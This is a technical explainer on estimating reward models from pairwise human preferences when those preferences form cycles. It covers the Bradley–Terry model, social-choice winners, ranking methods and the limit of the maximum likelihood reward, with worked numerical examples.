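# Estimating rewards from cyclic pairwise preferences, and when the best policy can be recovered

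## Pairwise comparisons, cycles and what "optimal" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Usually, an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward function to these pairwise comparisons, which assigns each response a number, and then train the model to produce responses with high numbers. This procedure assumes that responses can be ranked on one scale. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no such scale exists, and it is unclear what the fitted reward measures or which behaviour would count as best.

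### From comparisons to a policy

Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easy to give. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ease to people being far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists beverages, carbon typewriter ribbons and moral values among the things researchers have asked people to compare in pairs.

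*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to illustrate the typical pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Existing models generate K responses to a prompt, and a labeller ranks them. The developers split the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, train a reward model on them, and fine-tune the language model using that reward.

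The fine-tuned model is a policy, a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Fine-tuning usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the idealised solution, each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Halpern and colleagues point out that when β is large, even a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability, so seemingly minor errors in the reward can matter in the policy.

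For now, we consider a single prompt and a finite set of n responses. Each entry P(i≻j) of the preference matrix P is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response i to response j. The entries satisfy P(i≻j) + P(j≻i) = 1, with P(i≻i) = 1/2. There are no other restrictions, so the matrix has n(n−1)/2 free entries. Response i beats response j if P(i≻j) is above 1/2.

### The Bradley–Terry model

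The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that all these numbers come from one reward per response:

P(i≻j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. The model is often easier to write in log-odds, because log[P(i≻j)/P(j≻i)] equals r_i − r_j. Equal rewards give a win probability of 1/2, a lead of log 2 (about 0.69) gives 2/3, and a lead of log 4 gives 4/5.

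Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. According to Cattelan, Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) proposed it independently, and Thurstone's 1927 model differs only in using the normal curve instead of the logistic one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from a behavioural explanation of the formula, in which an annotator has a fixed utility for each response. Each comparison adds independent Gumbel noise to both utilities, and the annotator picks the response with the higher result. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

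Fitting the model means finding the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE). A comparison in which the annotator chose i and rejected j has probability σ(r_i − r_j), the whole dataset has the product of these probabilities, and maximising the product is the same as minimising

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))),

with one term for each comparison. Only differences enter this loss. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so some convention has to pin the scale down: Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, set the average reward to zero, while statisticians often set one object's reward to zero. Either way n responses leave n−1 free numbers. For ten responses the model has 9 numbers with which to reproduce 45 probabilities, and the remaining 36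 must follow from them.

### A cycle of three responses

The following preference matrix is an example with three responses, A, B and C. Each entry is the probability that an annotator prefers the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, no Bradley–Terry rewards can fit all three preferences, as Dong and colleagues show with this same example. The rewards would need to satisfy r_A − r_B = log 2, r_B − r_C = log 2 and r_C − r_A = log 2. The left sides of these equations sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, but the right sides sum to 3 log 2. Rewards can satisfy any two of the equations. For example, rewards of 2 log 2, log 2 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the first two probabilities exactly,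 but they imply that A beats C with probability 4/5, when the true probability is 1/3.

The cycle sum is the sum of the log-odds around a loop. If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, the cycle sum is zero on every loop, by the cancellation above. The converse also holds, provided no probability is 0 or 1. If the cycle sum is zero on every loop of three that passes through A, we can reproduce every entry of the matrix by giving A a reward of zero and each other response a reward equal to its log-odds against A.

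Such a matrix can arise even when every annotator ranks the responses consistently. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, obtain it from three equal groups. From best to worst, the first group ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B (the first and third groups), B to C (the first and second), and C to A (the second and third). This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the eighteenth century. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the matrix for arbitrary group sizes, and the majority cycle persists as long as each group makes up less than half of the population.

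One person can produce the same pattern by weighing several attributes. Suppose three responses rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity, and C > A > B on brevity. Someone who picks the response that is better on more attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. If the person instead judges each comparison on one attribute chosen at random, each of these choices has probability 2/3, as in the table. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every labeller has a strict ranking, but *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that human choices can be intransitive. A later section covers how often cycles occur in actual preference data.

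### Two senses in which a reward can fit

"A reward fits the preferences" can mean two things, and they come apart even where there is no cycle.

In the weaker sense, a reward only has to match the order of the preferences, meaning that r_i > r_j whenever i beats j, whatever the size of the majority. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If every response lost to some other response, one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and, in a finite set, would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle. So if there are no cycles, some response beats all the others. We can construct the reward by giving that response the highest value and repeating with the rest. It is enough to check for cycles of three, because any longer majority cycle contains one.

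The stronger meaning requires the reward to match the probabilities, so that σ(r_i − r_j) equals P(i≻j) for every pair. This is possible only if every cycle sum is zero, and preferences can satisfy the order condition without meeting this one. Suppose two thirds of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the remaining third rank them in reverse. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. This order is transitive, but the cycle sum is log 2, and the first two probabilities would require A to beat C with probability 4/5 under the Bradley–Terry model. Much of the later theory concerns misspecification in this wider sense, where no reward in the model can produce the true matrix. Majority cycles are its most severe form.

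How a dataset is built also affects whether a Bradley–Terry model can represent its preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that any distribution over chosen and rejected responses induces a matrix of preference probabilities, one for each pair, and that the learner is trained on data from this matrix. Pukdee and colleagues examine a common practice in which a judge picks the best of N sampled responses and the developers pair it with a random one of the others. In their idealised setting, the judge follows a true reward without error, so the better response wins every recorded comparison. The log-odds are then infinite and no finite reward matches the probabilities, although the true reward matches the order perfectly.

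### What can replace "the policy with the highest reward"

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response, so there is little dispute about which response is optimal. Pásztor and colleagues write that, without a reward, optimality is ill-defined when no response beats all the others. Social choice theory and game theory offer several alternative definitions, four of which are relevant here.

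| Target | Definition | Always exists? | In the three-response cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | A response that beats each other response | No | None |
| Borda winner | The response with the highest average probability of winning against an opponent drawn from a stated distribution | Yes, possibly with ties | All three tie at 1/2 under uniform opponents |
| Top cycle | The smallest set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it | Yes | A, B and C together |
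| Von Neumann winner | A randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy | Yes | A, B and C with probability 1/3 each |

A preference matrix has at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other. A matrix that contains a cycle can still have one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The cycle affects only the order among the other three.

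*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from repeated contests between options, describes the Borda winner as the option that beats the others by the largest margin, rather than the one that beats the largest number of others. The paper also notes that the Borda winner need not be the Condorcet winner.

Suppose that A beats both B and C with probability 0.51 and that B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score because its average win probability is about 0.70, compared with 0.51 for A.

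The Borda winner also depends on which opponents are included. Adding an exact copy of B to the running example means that a uniformly drawn opponent is B half the time. A's score rises to 13/24, B's stays at 12/24 and C's falls to 11/24, so A now wins even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) raises this sensitivity to clones as an objection to the Borda winner. The objection is especially relevant to language models because they generate many paraphrases of the same answer.

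The top cycle is the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set, regardless of margin. A smallest set exists because the full set of responses qualifies trivially, and of any two qualifying sets, one contains the other. Otherwise each set would have a member the other lacks, and those two responses would have to beat each other. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that response. If we add to the running example a response D that loses to A, B and C, the top cycle excludes D but does not help choose among the other three.

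Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner, which exists for every preference matrix. They treat the matrix as a game in which two players each choose a response, possibly at random, and the preferred response wins. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a randomised strategy that wins at least half the time whatever the opponent does. Such a strategy is a von Neumann winner. Later papers call it the minimax winner or the Nash policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the unique von Neumann winner.

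In the running example, let w_A, w_B and w_C be the probabilities that the policy gives responses A, B and C. To win at least half the time against A, the policy needs w_C ≥ w_B. Against B it needs w_A ≥ w_C, and against C it needs w_B ≥ w_A. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal. The resulting policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of the time to some opponent.

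Unequal margins lead to less intuitive weights. In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. If A's probability of beating B rises from 2/3 to 0.9, the weight on C rises to about 0.55, and A and B get about 0.23 each. C gains weight because it beats A, which now beats B by a larger margin. Pásztor and colleagues object that randomising is itself undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical.

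### Which pairs the data contain

So far we have assumed that the whole matrix is known. A real dataset contains comparisons for only some pairs, and what a learner can recover depends on which ones. Conditions on which pairs the data must include are called "coverage" conditions.

The most basic condition is that the comparison graph is connected. This graph has a point for each response and a line between two responses if the data contain a comparison of them, and it is connected if one can get from any response to any other along these lines. Cattelan explains, for example, that two studies of beverages can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both. Otherwise one could add any constant to all the rewards in one study without contradicting any observation. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that connectedness does not guarantee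 a finite fit, since a response that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite reward. The exact condition for a finite fit, due to Zermelo and Ford, is that however one divides the responses into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other.

A cycle can be completely hidden even when the graph of compared pairs is connected. Pásztor and colleagues show this with annotators who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, where the choice of pairs to sample determines which option ranks highest. If the annotators compare only A with B and B with C, a reward fits the data without error and ranks A highest. If the only pair left out is A and B, B ranks highest, and if it is B and C, C ranks highest.

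Single-policy coverage requires the data to determine the value of one target policy, usually the optimal one, relative to a reference policy, but not the reward of every response. The reference is necessary because rewards have no natural zero. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) measures this coverage with a coefficient. Each candidate reward has an error on the value gap between target and reference, and a root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second. If it is small, any candidate reward with a small error on the data also has a small error on the value gap. When a true reward exists, the comparisons can be indirect. Comparing A with B and B with C determines how A compares with C, because reward differences add up.

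Without a reward, known comparisons cannot be added together to infer missing ones, so the data have to contain more of them. Unilateral coverage requires comparisons of the target policy with every possible opponent. The idea comes from two-player zero-sum games, where *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) studies what a learner can recover from a fixed dataset. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) explains that single-policy coverage includes only situations that arise when both players follow the target strategies, while unilateral coverage includes everything that can arise when either one deviates. Ye and colleagues use a closely related condition for preferences, with a coefficient that takes the worst case over opponents. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reports that single-policy coverage is not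 enough when learning from preferences without a reward.

The number of pairs that unilateral coverage requires depends on the target. In the four-response example with a Condorcet winner, the three of the six pairs that include the winner are enough, and the cycle among the other responses can go unobserved. In the three-response cycle, the von Neumann winner uses A, B and C, so every pair is necessary. Because the target isn't known in advance, one usually has to assume unilateral coverage, whereas one can check connectedness by looking at the dataset.

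It is safest to compare all n(n−1)/2 pairs, with enough annotators on each. This is feasible for small sets. Cattelan reports a study in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, 15 pairs in all. It is infeasible for language models because the set of possible responses is practically unlimited, so someone has to choose which pairs to compare, and that choice involves a trade-off. Pukdee and colleagues find that in best-of-N sampling, a larger N produces clearer wins but concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses, which leaves the comparison graph more weakly connected.

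## Ranking methods tested on cyclic preferences, from 2014 onward

Ranking researchers studied failures of the Bradley–Terry model before language models made them a practical concern. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal took several methods already in use for turning pairwise results into a ranking and asked what conditions the preference matrix must meet for each to find the best ranking. A year later, they and two co-authors studied matrices with cycles. The items being ranked may be teams, documents or drugs, but the same mathematics applies to responses to a prompt.

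### Conditions weaker than Bradley–Terry

Rajkumar and Agarwal assume that comparisons are drawn independently. A fixed distribution selects the pair, and the preference matrix gives each item's chance of winning. Every pair can come up, but some may come up more often than others. The best ranking is the one that disagrees least with the outcomes of such comparisons. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, this is the majority order, however often each pair comes up.

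The four methods start from the estimate P̂(i≻j), the share of comparisons between i and j that i won. Matrix Borda adds up each response's estimated probabilities of beating each opponent. Because it adds proportions instead of raw wins, an opponent does not count for more when the data contain more comparisons with it. Rank Centrality sets up a random walk over the responses, in which the chance of moving from i to j is proportional to P̂(j≻i), and ranks responses by the share of time the walk spends at each. HodgeRank uses least squares to find rewards whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds. The fourth method is the Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

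Rank Centrality and HodgeRank find the best ranking when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For Rank Centrality the reason is a balance of flows. If the walk spends time at each response in proportion to e^(r_i), the flow from i to j is proportional to

e^(r_i) · P(j≻i) = e^(r_i) · e^(r_j) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so the flows in both directions cancel and the shares stay constant. The response with the highest reward therefore gets the largest share.

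Matrix Borda and the MLE need less. They find the best ranking under what Rajkumar and Agarwal call the low-noise condition:

if P(i≻j) > 1/2, then Σ_k P(i≻k) > Σ_k P(j≻k).

This condition means that whenever i beats j, i also has the higher total win probability. Borda counting works under this condition because it ranks by those totals. The MLE works too, which is more surprising, as the paper's abstract notes. When every pair has equal weight in the likelihood, the MLE ranks responses exactly as Borda counting does. The next section explains why.

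Any Bradley–Terry matrix meets the low-noise condition, because a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent. Other matrices can meet it too. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 and C with 0.6, while B beats C with 0.7. The totals are 1.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, which agrees with the majorities, so Borda counting and the MLE rank the three correctly. But Rank Centrality puts C above B, because its random walk spends about 60% of the time at A, 22% at C and 18% at B. The walk is mostly at A, and from there it moves to C four times as often as to B because C loses to A less heavily. HodgeRank also puts C above B, because B's heavy loss to A counts for more in log-odds than in probabilities.

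The third condition, generalised low noise, lets opponents count unequally. It requires only that some set of weights α_k exists for which

if P(i≻j) > 1/2, then Σ_k α_k P(i≻k) > Σ_k α_k P(j≻k).

Setting every weight to 1 gives the low-noise condition. Rajkumar and Agarwal find the weights with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes of points with a plane. They represent each response as a point whose coordinates are its win probabilities against every response, including 1/2 against itself. They then use the SVM to look for a direction in which the winner of every observed majority lies further along than the loser, and rank the responses by their position along that direction.

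In his doctoral thesis, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rajkumar (2018) claims that an SVM-based method finds the optimal ranking for every acyclic preference matrix. The linear condition above holds whenever such a matrix is invertible, as almost all are, because one can pick any scores in the majority order and solve for the weights that produce them. But it can fail when the matrix is not invertible. Suppose A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, B beats C and D with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and C beats D with probability 0.6. These preferences are acyclic, but A's row minus B's row is the negative of C's row minus D's row, so any weights that put A above B put C below D, contrary to the majority preference.

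All these results come with bounds on the number of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a bound of this kind for matrix Borda. With m comparisons of every pair, the probability of any error in the ranking is at most

[n(n−1)/2] · exp(−mγ²/n),

where γ is the smallest difference between two responses' totals. If pairs come up at random, the total number of comparisons has to be large enough for the rarest pair to reach about m.

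Borda counting needs few comparisons per pair because it pools evidence from all opponents. Suppose there are 100 responses, and the leader's average win probability is at least 0.1 above any other response's. By the same inequality, eight comparisons per pair are then enough to find the leader with 95% probability. The total is still nearly 40,000 comparisons because there are 4,950 pairs.

### When win totals mislead without a cycle

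The low-noise condition can fail even when the preference matrix is transitive. For example, it fails when A beats both B and C with probability 0.55 and B beats C with probability 0.95.

| | A | B | C | Total against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 1/2 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The majority order is A, B, C, but Borda counting puts B above the Condorcet winner A, as in the similar example in the previous section. The MLE does the same when every pair has equal weight. Rank Centrality also puts B first, since its random walk spends 49% of its time at B and 38% at A. More data makes the wrong order more certain, because the quantities these methods estimate themselves rank B above A.

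The generalised low-noise condition holds here. If C is given no weight as an opponent, the scores are 1.05 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.50 for C, including each response's 1/2 against itself. Only B's large win over C caused the problem, and the SVM can discount it.

Whether ranking B first is an error depends on the target. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) prove guarantees for counting wins that impose no condition on the preference matrix. They call the method Copeland counting, but it is a form of Borda counting because it counts individual comparisons won instead of opponents beaten. They need no condition because they define the true ranking as the ranking by average win probability, which puts B first. Rajkumar and Agarwal need the low-noise condition because they judge the same count by whether it agrees with the majorities.

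A developer training a language model should accept B if the goal is the response most likely to beat a random alternative, but not if the goal is a response that no alternative beats. The scores from an ordinary reward model don't show when these goals call for different responses.

### Methods that put the winners first

In the three-response cycle from the previous section, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB tie for best. Each contradicts one majority and disagrees with 4/9 of new comparisons if all pairs are equally common. Rajkumar notes that finding a ranking with minimal disagreement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case with many responses.

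Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues (2015), in *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, therefore require only that a method put the "good" responses at the top, with the others in any order. If there is a Condorcet winner, it should come first. Otherwise, the members of the top cycle, or of another set of winners from social choice theory, should come first. One such set is the Copeland set, the responses that beat the largest number of opponents. Another is the Markov set, which comes from a random walk and is defined below.

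Rajkumar and colleagues show that the older methods can fail this test, and the thesis adds that none of them is guaranteed to rank the members of these sets ahead of the rest. In the 0.55/0.95 example, most of them fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. Most also fail to rank the top cycle first when two responses are added to the three-response cycle. Let A, B and C each beat both D and E with probability 0.55, and let D beat E with probability 0.95. The top cycle is A, B and C. Their win probabilities add up to 2.10 each and D's add up to 2.30, so Borda counting and the equally weighted MLE rank D first. Rank Centrality and HodgeRank also rank D first.

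The SVM instead fails because no direction can make all the differences between the responses' points positive around a cycle. For a cycle of A, B and C, these differences are A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, which sum to zero. A cycle anywhere in the matrix has this effect, even one among the worst responses. An SVM that tolerates some errors is no longer guaranteed to order the pairs that matter correctly.

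Rajkumar's thesis names three replacements: matrix Copeland, unweighted Markov and parametric Markov. Matrix Copeland ranks responses by how many opponents each beats by majority, ignoring the margins. It always ranks the whole top cycle first, because if m responses lie outside the cycle, each member of the cycle beats all m of them, while a response outside can beat at most the other m − 1.

The unweighted Markov method uses Rank Centrality's random walk but replaces each preference probability with the majority result. In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016), a walk over n responses has probability 1/(n−1) of moving to each response that beats the current one, and otherwise it stays. The Markov set contains the responses where the walk spends the most time in the long run. Once the walk enters the top cycle it can't leave, because no response outside the cycle beats any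 response inside, so its long-run share of time on the responses outside is zero.

| Method | Sufficient condition for the best ranking | First place in the 0.55/0.95 example | First place with five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality, HodgeRank | Bradley–Terry | B | D |
| Matrix Borda, equally weighted MLE | Low noise | B | D |
| SVM | Generalised low noise | A | No exact solution |
| Matrix Copeland | No cycles | A | A, B and C tied |
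| Unweighted Markov | Guarantee concerns the top, not the full ranking | A | A, B and C tied |

*BallotRank* (2026) keeps some information about margins. It adapts PageRank, the random-walk method behind Google's original search ranking, to elections. It draws a link from the loser of each pairwise contest to the winner and weights it by the margin, so 363 votes against 300 give a link of weight 63. No link leads away from a Condorcet winner, so a walk that follows only these links ends there. Rank Centrality has links in both directions, which is how B could overtake A. BallotRank assumes that every pair has a result.

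Ignoring margins has a cost in data. Matrix Copeland is only sure to work if the sample has every relevant majority the right way round, and a narrow majority takes many comparisons to establish. Alqithami (2026), in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, bounds the probability that a sample gets any majority wrong by

2 Σ exp(−2 m_ij Δ_ij²),

with one term per pair, where m_ij is the number of comparisons and Δ_ij is the distance of P(i≻j) from 1/2. For the 0.55/0.95 example, this guarantees the right majorities with 95% probability after about 880 comparisons per pair. If the two narrow wins were 0.501 instead of 0.55, the figure would exceed two million. With 100 responses and every majority at 0.6, it is about 610 per pair, against the eight that Borda counting needed to find a clear leader.

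Small samples are especially unreliable when preferences form a cycle. With nine comparisons per pair in the three-response example, each majority has about a 14% chance of being wrong. In about 37% of such samples, one or two majorities are wrong and the cycle disappears, so Matrix Copeland reports a Condorcet winner where none exists. With about 87 comparisons per pair, the chance of any wrong majority falls below 5%.

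### How many pairs are necessary

These figures assume that the data contain every pair. Dey studies how many pairs a learner must query when each query reveals the true majority without noise. The learner can choose each pair based on earlier answers, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

Finding a Condorcet winner among n responses, or establishing that there is none, requires comparing at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 pairs. A knockout tournament first compares n − 1 pairs. Every response except the tournament's winner has lost at least once, so only that response can be the Condorcet winner, and it is then compared with the responses it has not yet met. For 1,000 responses, this takes at most 1,989 of the 499,500 pairs.

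Finding a set of winners can require far more comparisons. Dey proves that finding the Copeland set or the Markov set can require comparing all n(n−1)/2 pairs. The proof arranges an odd number of responses in a circle, where each beats the half of the others that follow it clockwise. By symmetry, all of them are in the winning set. If u beats v, reversing that one result removes u from the set. A learner that skipped that pair therefore cannot tell whether u belongs in the set. Because this is true of any pair, the learner has to compare them all.

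The three-response cycle is the smallest case of this construction. For the top cycle, Dey proves a slightly weaker lower bound, of order n². But this is a worst-case bound. If the top cycle has at most k members and k stays fixed as n grows, on the order of n log n pairs are enough for all the sets he considers.

This saving depends on choosing the pairs adaptively. Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, develop algorithms that do so with noisy comparisons, for the top cycle and several related sets. A developer who collects labels in rounds could use the same idea, but one working with an existing dataset can't. A fixed design must include every pair to guarantee finding even the Condorcet winner for any preference matrix. Suppose the data contain every pair except u against v, and both beat all the other options. The winner is whichever of the two beats the other,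 and the data don't show which.

### What can be inferred about missing pairs

Ranking responses from fewer pairs requires an assumption about how the pairs relate. Rajkumar's thesis assumes that a suitable transformation of the preference matrix has low rank, so all its entries can be computed from a few numbers per response. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, the matrix of log-odds has rank at most two. Given this assumption, the thesis's method produces a good ranking from about n log n pairs selected uniformly at random, each compared about log n times.

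Real data are rarely missing at random. Labellers see the responses a particular model produced, and developers often select the pairs they consider informative. Crippa and Fedchenko (2024) drop the assumption of random missingness and study what the observed pairs still determine. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these pairs determine the ranking if and only if the comparison graph is connected. Reward differences can then be added along a path of comparisons between any two responses. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker assumption, which says that if i beats j, then i does at least as well as j against every third response. It doesn't allow differences to be added in this way, so a connected graph determines only part of the ranking.

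*Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) uses an even weaker assumption. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that some ranking exists in which each response beats every lower one at least half the time. Apart from exact ties, this is the same as having no majority cycle, so it can hold even when the low-noise condition fails. A maximum score estimator picks the ranking that agrees with the most observed comparisons. In the 0.55/0.95 example, with one comparison per pair, the order A, B, C agrees with an expected 2.05 of the three outcomes, and B, A, C with 1.95. The estimator thus puts A first where Borda counting and the MLE put B, though the gap is small and takes a lot of data to detect.

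The estimator allows many pairs to be missing, partly because it assumes transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the assumption implies that A beats C, so that pair doesn't need to be compared. Transitivity doesn't determine the order of B and C when A beats both. When preferences are cyclic, the first inference is wrong, and a single missing pair can hide the error, as the previous section showed. Even if the data contain all three pairs of the three-response cycle equally often, three rankings tie and the choice between them depends on sampling noise.

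Alqithami makes no transitivity assumption and estimates the set of winners directly. The method replaces each yes-or-no majority with a smooth score, σ((P(i≻j) − 1/2)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the change at 1/2 sharper. A response belongs to the top cycle exactly when chains of majority wins lead from it to every other response, so the method scores each response by the strength of its best chain to the opponent it reaches least well. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, and smooth versions of the minimum and maximum replace the exact ones. A second score is for the uncovered set, which excludes any response that loses to an opponent that also beats everything the response beats.

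Smoothing prevents a tiny change in an estimate from abruptly changing the set of winners, and it lets developers train a predictor of P on examples whose winners they know. It also brings back the problem with narrow wins. Alqithami gives an example in which A beats B and C with probability 0.501 each, and B beats C with probability 0.9. He proves that at a temperature of 0.035, the uncovered-set score ranks B above A even when the probabilities are known exactly. His general error bound for the top cycle gives no guarantee at this temperature with 24 responses and full-length chains, because it exceeds one.

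In simulated problems with 24 responses, training on the exact uncovered set modestly raised F1, a measure of overlap that equals 1 for a perfect match, to 0.668 from 0.633 and 0.629 for two ordinary predictors. But the method recovered the exact set in only 1.16% of cases. There is little reason so far to prefer the learned models on human data. On 36 collections of human rankings, a simple posterior estimate based on win counts scored 0.874, slightly ahead of the better of two learned models at 0.870.

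The smooth score also does not solve the problem of missing pairs. Alqithami's estimate from counts enters 1/2 for a pair without data. If every entry is 1/2, each response gets an uncovered-set score of 5/8 at any temperature, so a threshold of one half would accept them all without evidence. Alqithami therefore separates the score from a logical certificate, which uses only majorities that the data establish. A response is certainly in the uncovered set if, for every opponent, it is known to beat either that opponent or a third response that beats that opponent. It is certainly out if some opponent is known to beat it and, for each third response, the known results show that the opponent beats the third response or the third response beats the original one. If these two tests classify every response, the remaining pairs cannot change the set. Otherwise, settling the set requires more comparisons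 or a further assumption.

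## What the maximum likelihood reward converges to when no reward fits

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood without checking whether any reward could reproduce the preference matrix. If none can, the fitted reward still converges with more data to a limit that depends on the preference matrix and on how often annotators compare each pair.

### The closest Bradley–Terry matrix

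Let w_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. With unlimited data, the average loss per comparison is

L(r) = −Σ w_ij [P(i≻j) log σ(r_i − r_j) + P(j≻i) log σ(r_j − r_i)],

with one term for each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* splits this loss into two parts, only one of which depends on the reward:

L(r) = H + Σ w_ij KL(P(i≻j) ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)).

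H is the average entropy of the annotators' choices, the unpredictability that would remain even if one knew the preference matrix exactly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability q is from the true probability p:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The MLE therefore converges to the rewards whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average divergence from the true ones. If some reward fits every compared pair exactly, the MLE converges to it. Otherwise, it converges to a compromise that weights each pair by how often it is compared, so pairs that are never compared have no effect.

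The divergence penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is 1.61 when the predicted probability is 0.99 and the true one is 0.5, but only 0.64 when the two are swapped. The fitted rewards therefore tend to move closer together when compared pairs contradict each other.

When the probabilities are near 1/2, the divergence is about one eighth of the squared error in log-odds. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the MLE's limit is then a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. This fit is almost the same as HodgeRank from the previous section, with each pair weighted by its frequency.

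Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r_i to zero gives one condition for each response:

Σ_j w_ij P(i≻j) = Σ_j w_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is response i's actual share of wins, and the right side is the share that the rewards predict. The MLE makes these shares equal for every response, even when its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. The loss is convex, so any rewards that meet these conditions minimise it. If the comparison graph is connected, they are unique up to an added constant.

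For fixed weights, any two preference matrices with the same n totals give the same rewards. In the three-response cycle with equal weights, each response's win over one opponent offsets its loss to the other, so its total is the same as if annotators had chosen by tossing a coin. The MLE therefore gives the same rewards for strong cyclic preferences as for complete indifference.

### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

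Suppose that the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution D, as when a language model generates both. The weight w_ij is then proportional to D_i × D_j. Dividing the condition for response i by D_i gives

Σ_j D_j P(i≻j) = Σ_j D_j σ(r_i − r_j).

Both sums can include j = i, since this adds the same D_i/2 to each. The left side is then i's Borda score against opponents drawn from D. The right side is f(r_i), where f(t) = Σ_j D_j σ(t − r_j). Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Uniform sampling of pairs is the special case where all the D_j are equal.

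According to Halpern and colleagues, the condition on win totals was already in Zermelo's work, and Bradley, Terry and Ford later found it independently. All of them assumed that a true reward exists. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues with the form closest to the one above, which drops this assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) then restated the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result also explains why the equally weighted MLE finds the majority order under the low-noise condition of the previous section.

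Idealised fine-tuning on this reward multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr), so the responses with the highest Borda scores increase in probability by the largest factor. A response with a lower score can still be the most likely after training if its starting probability was much higher.

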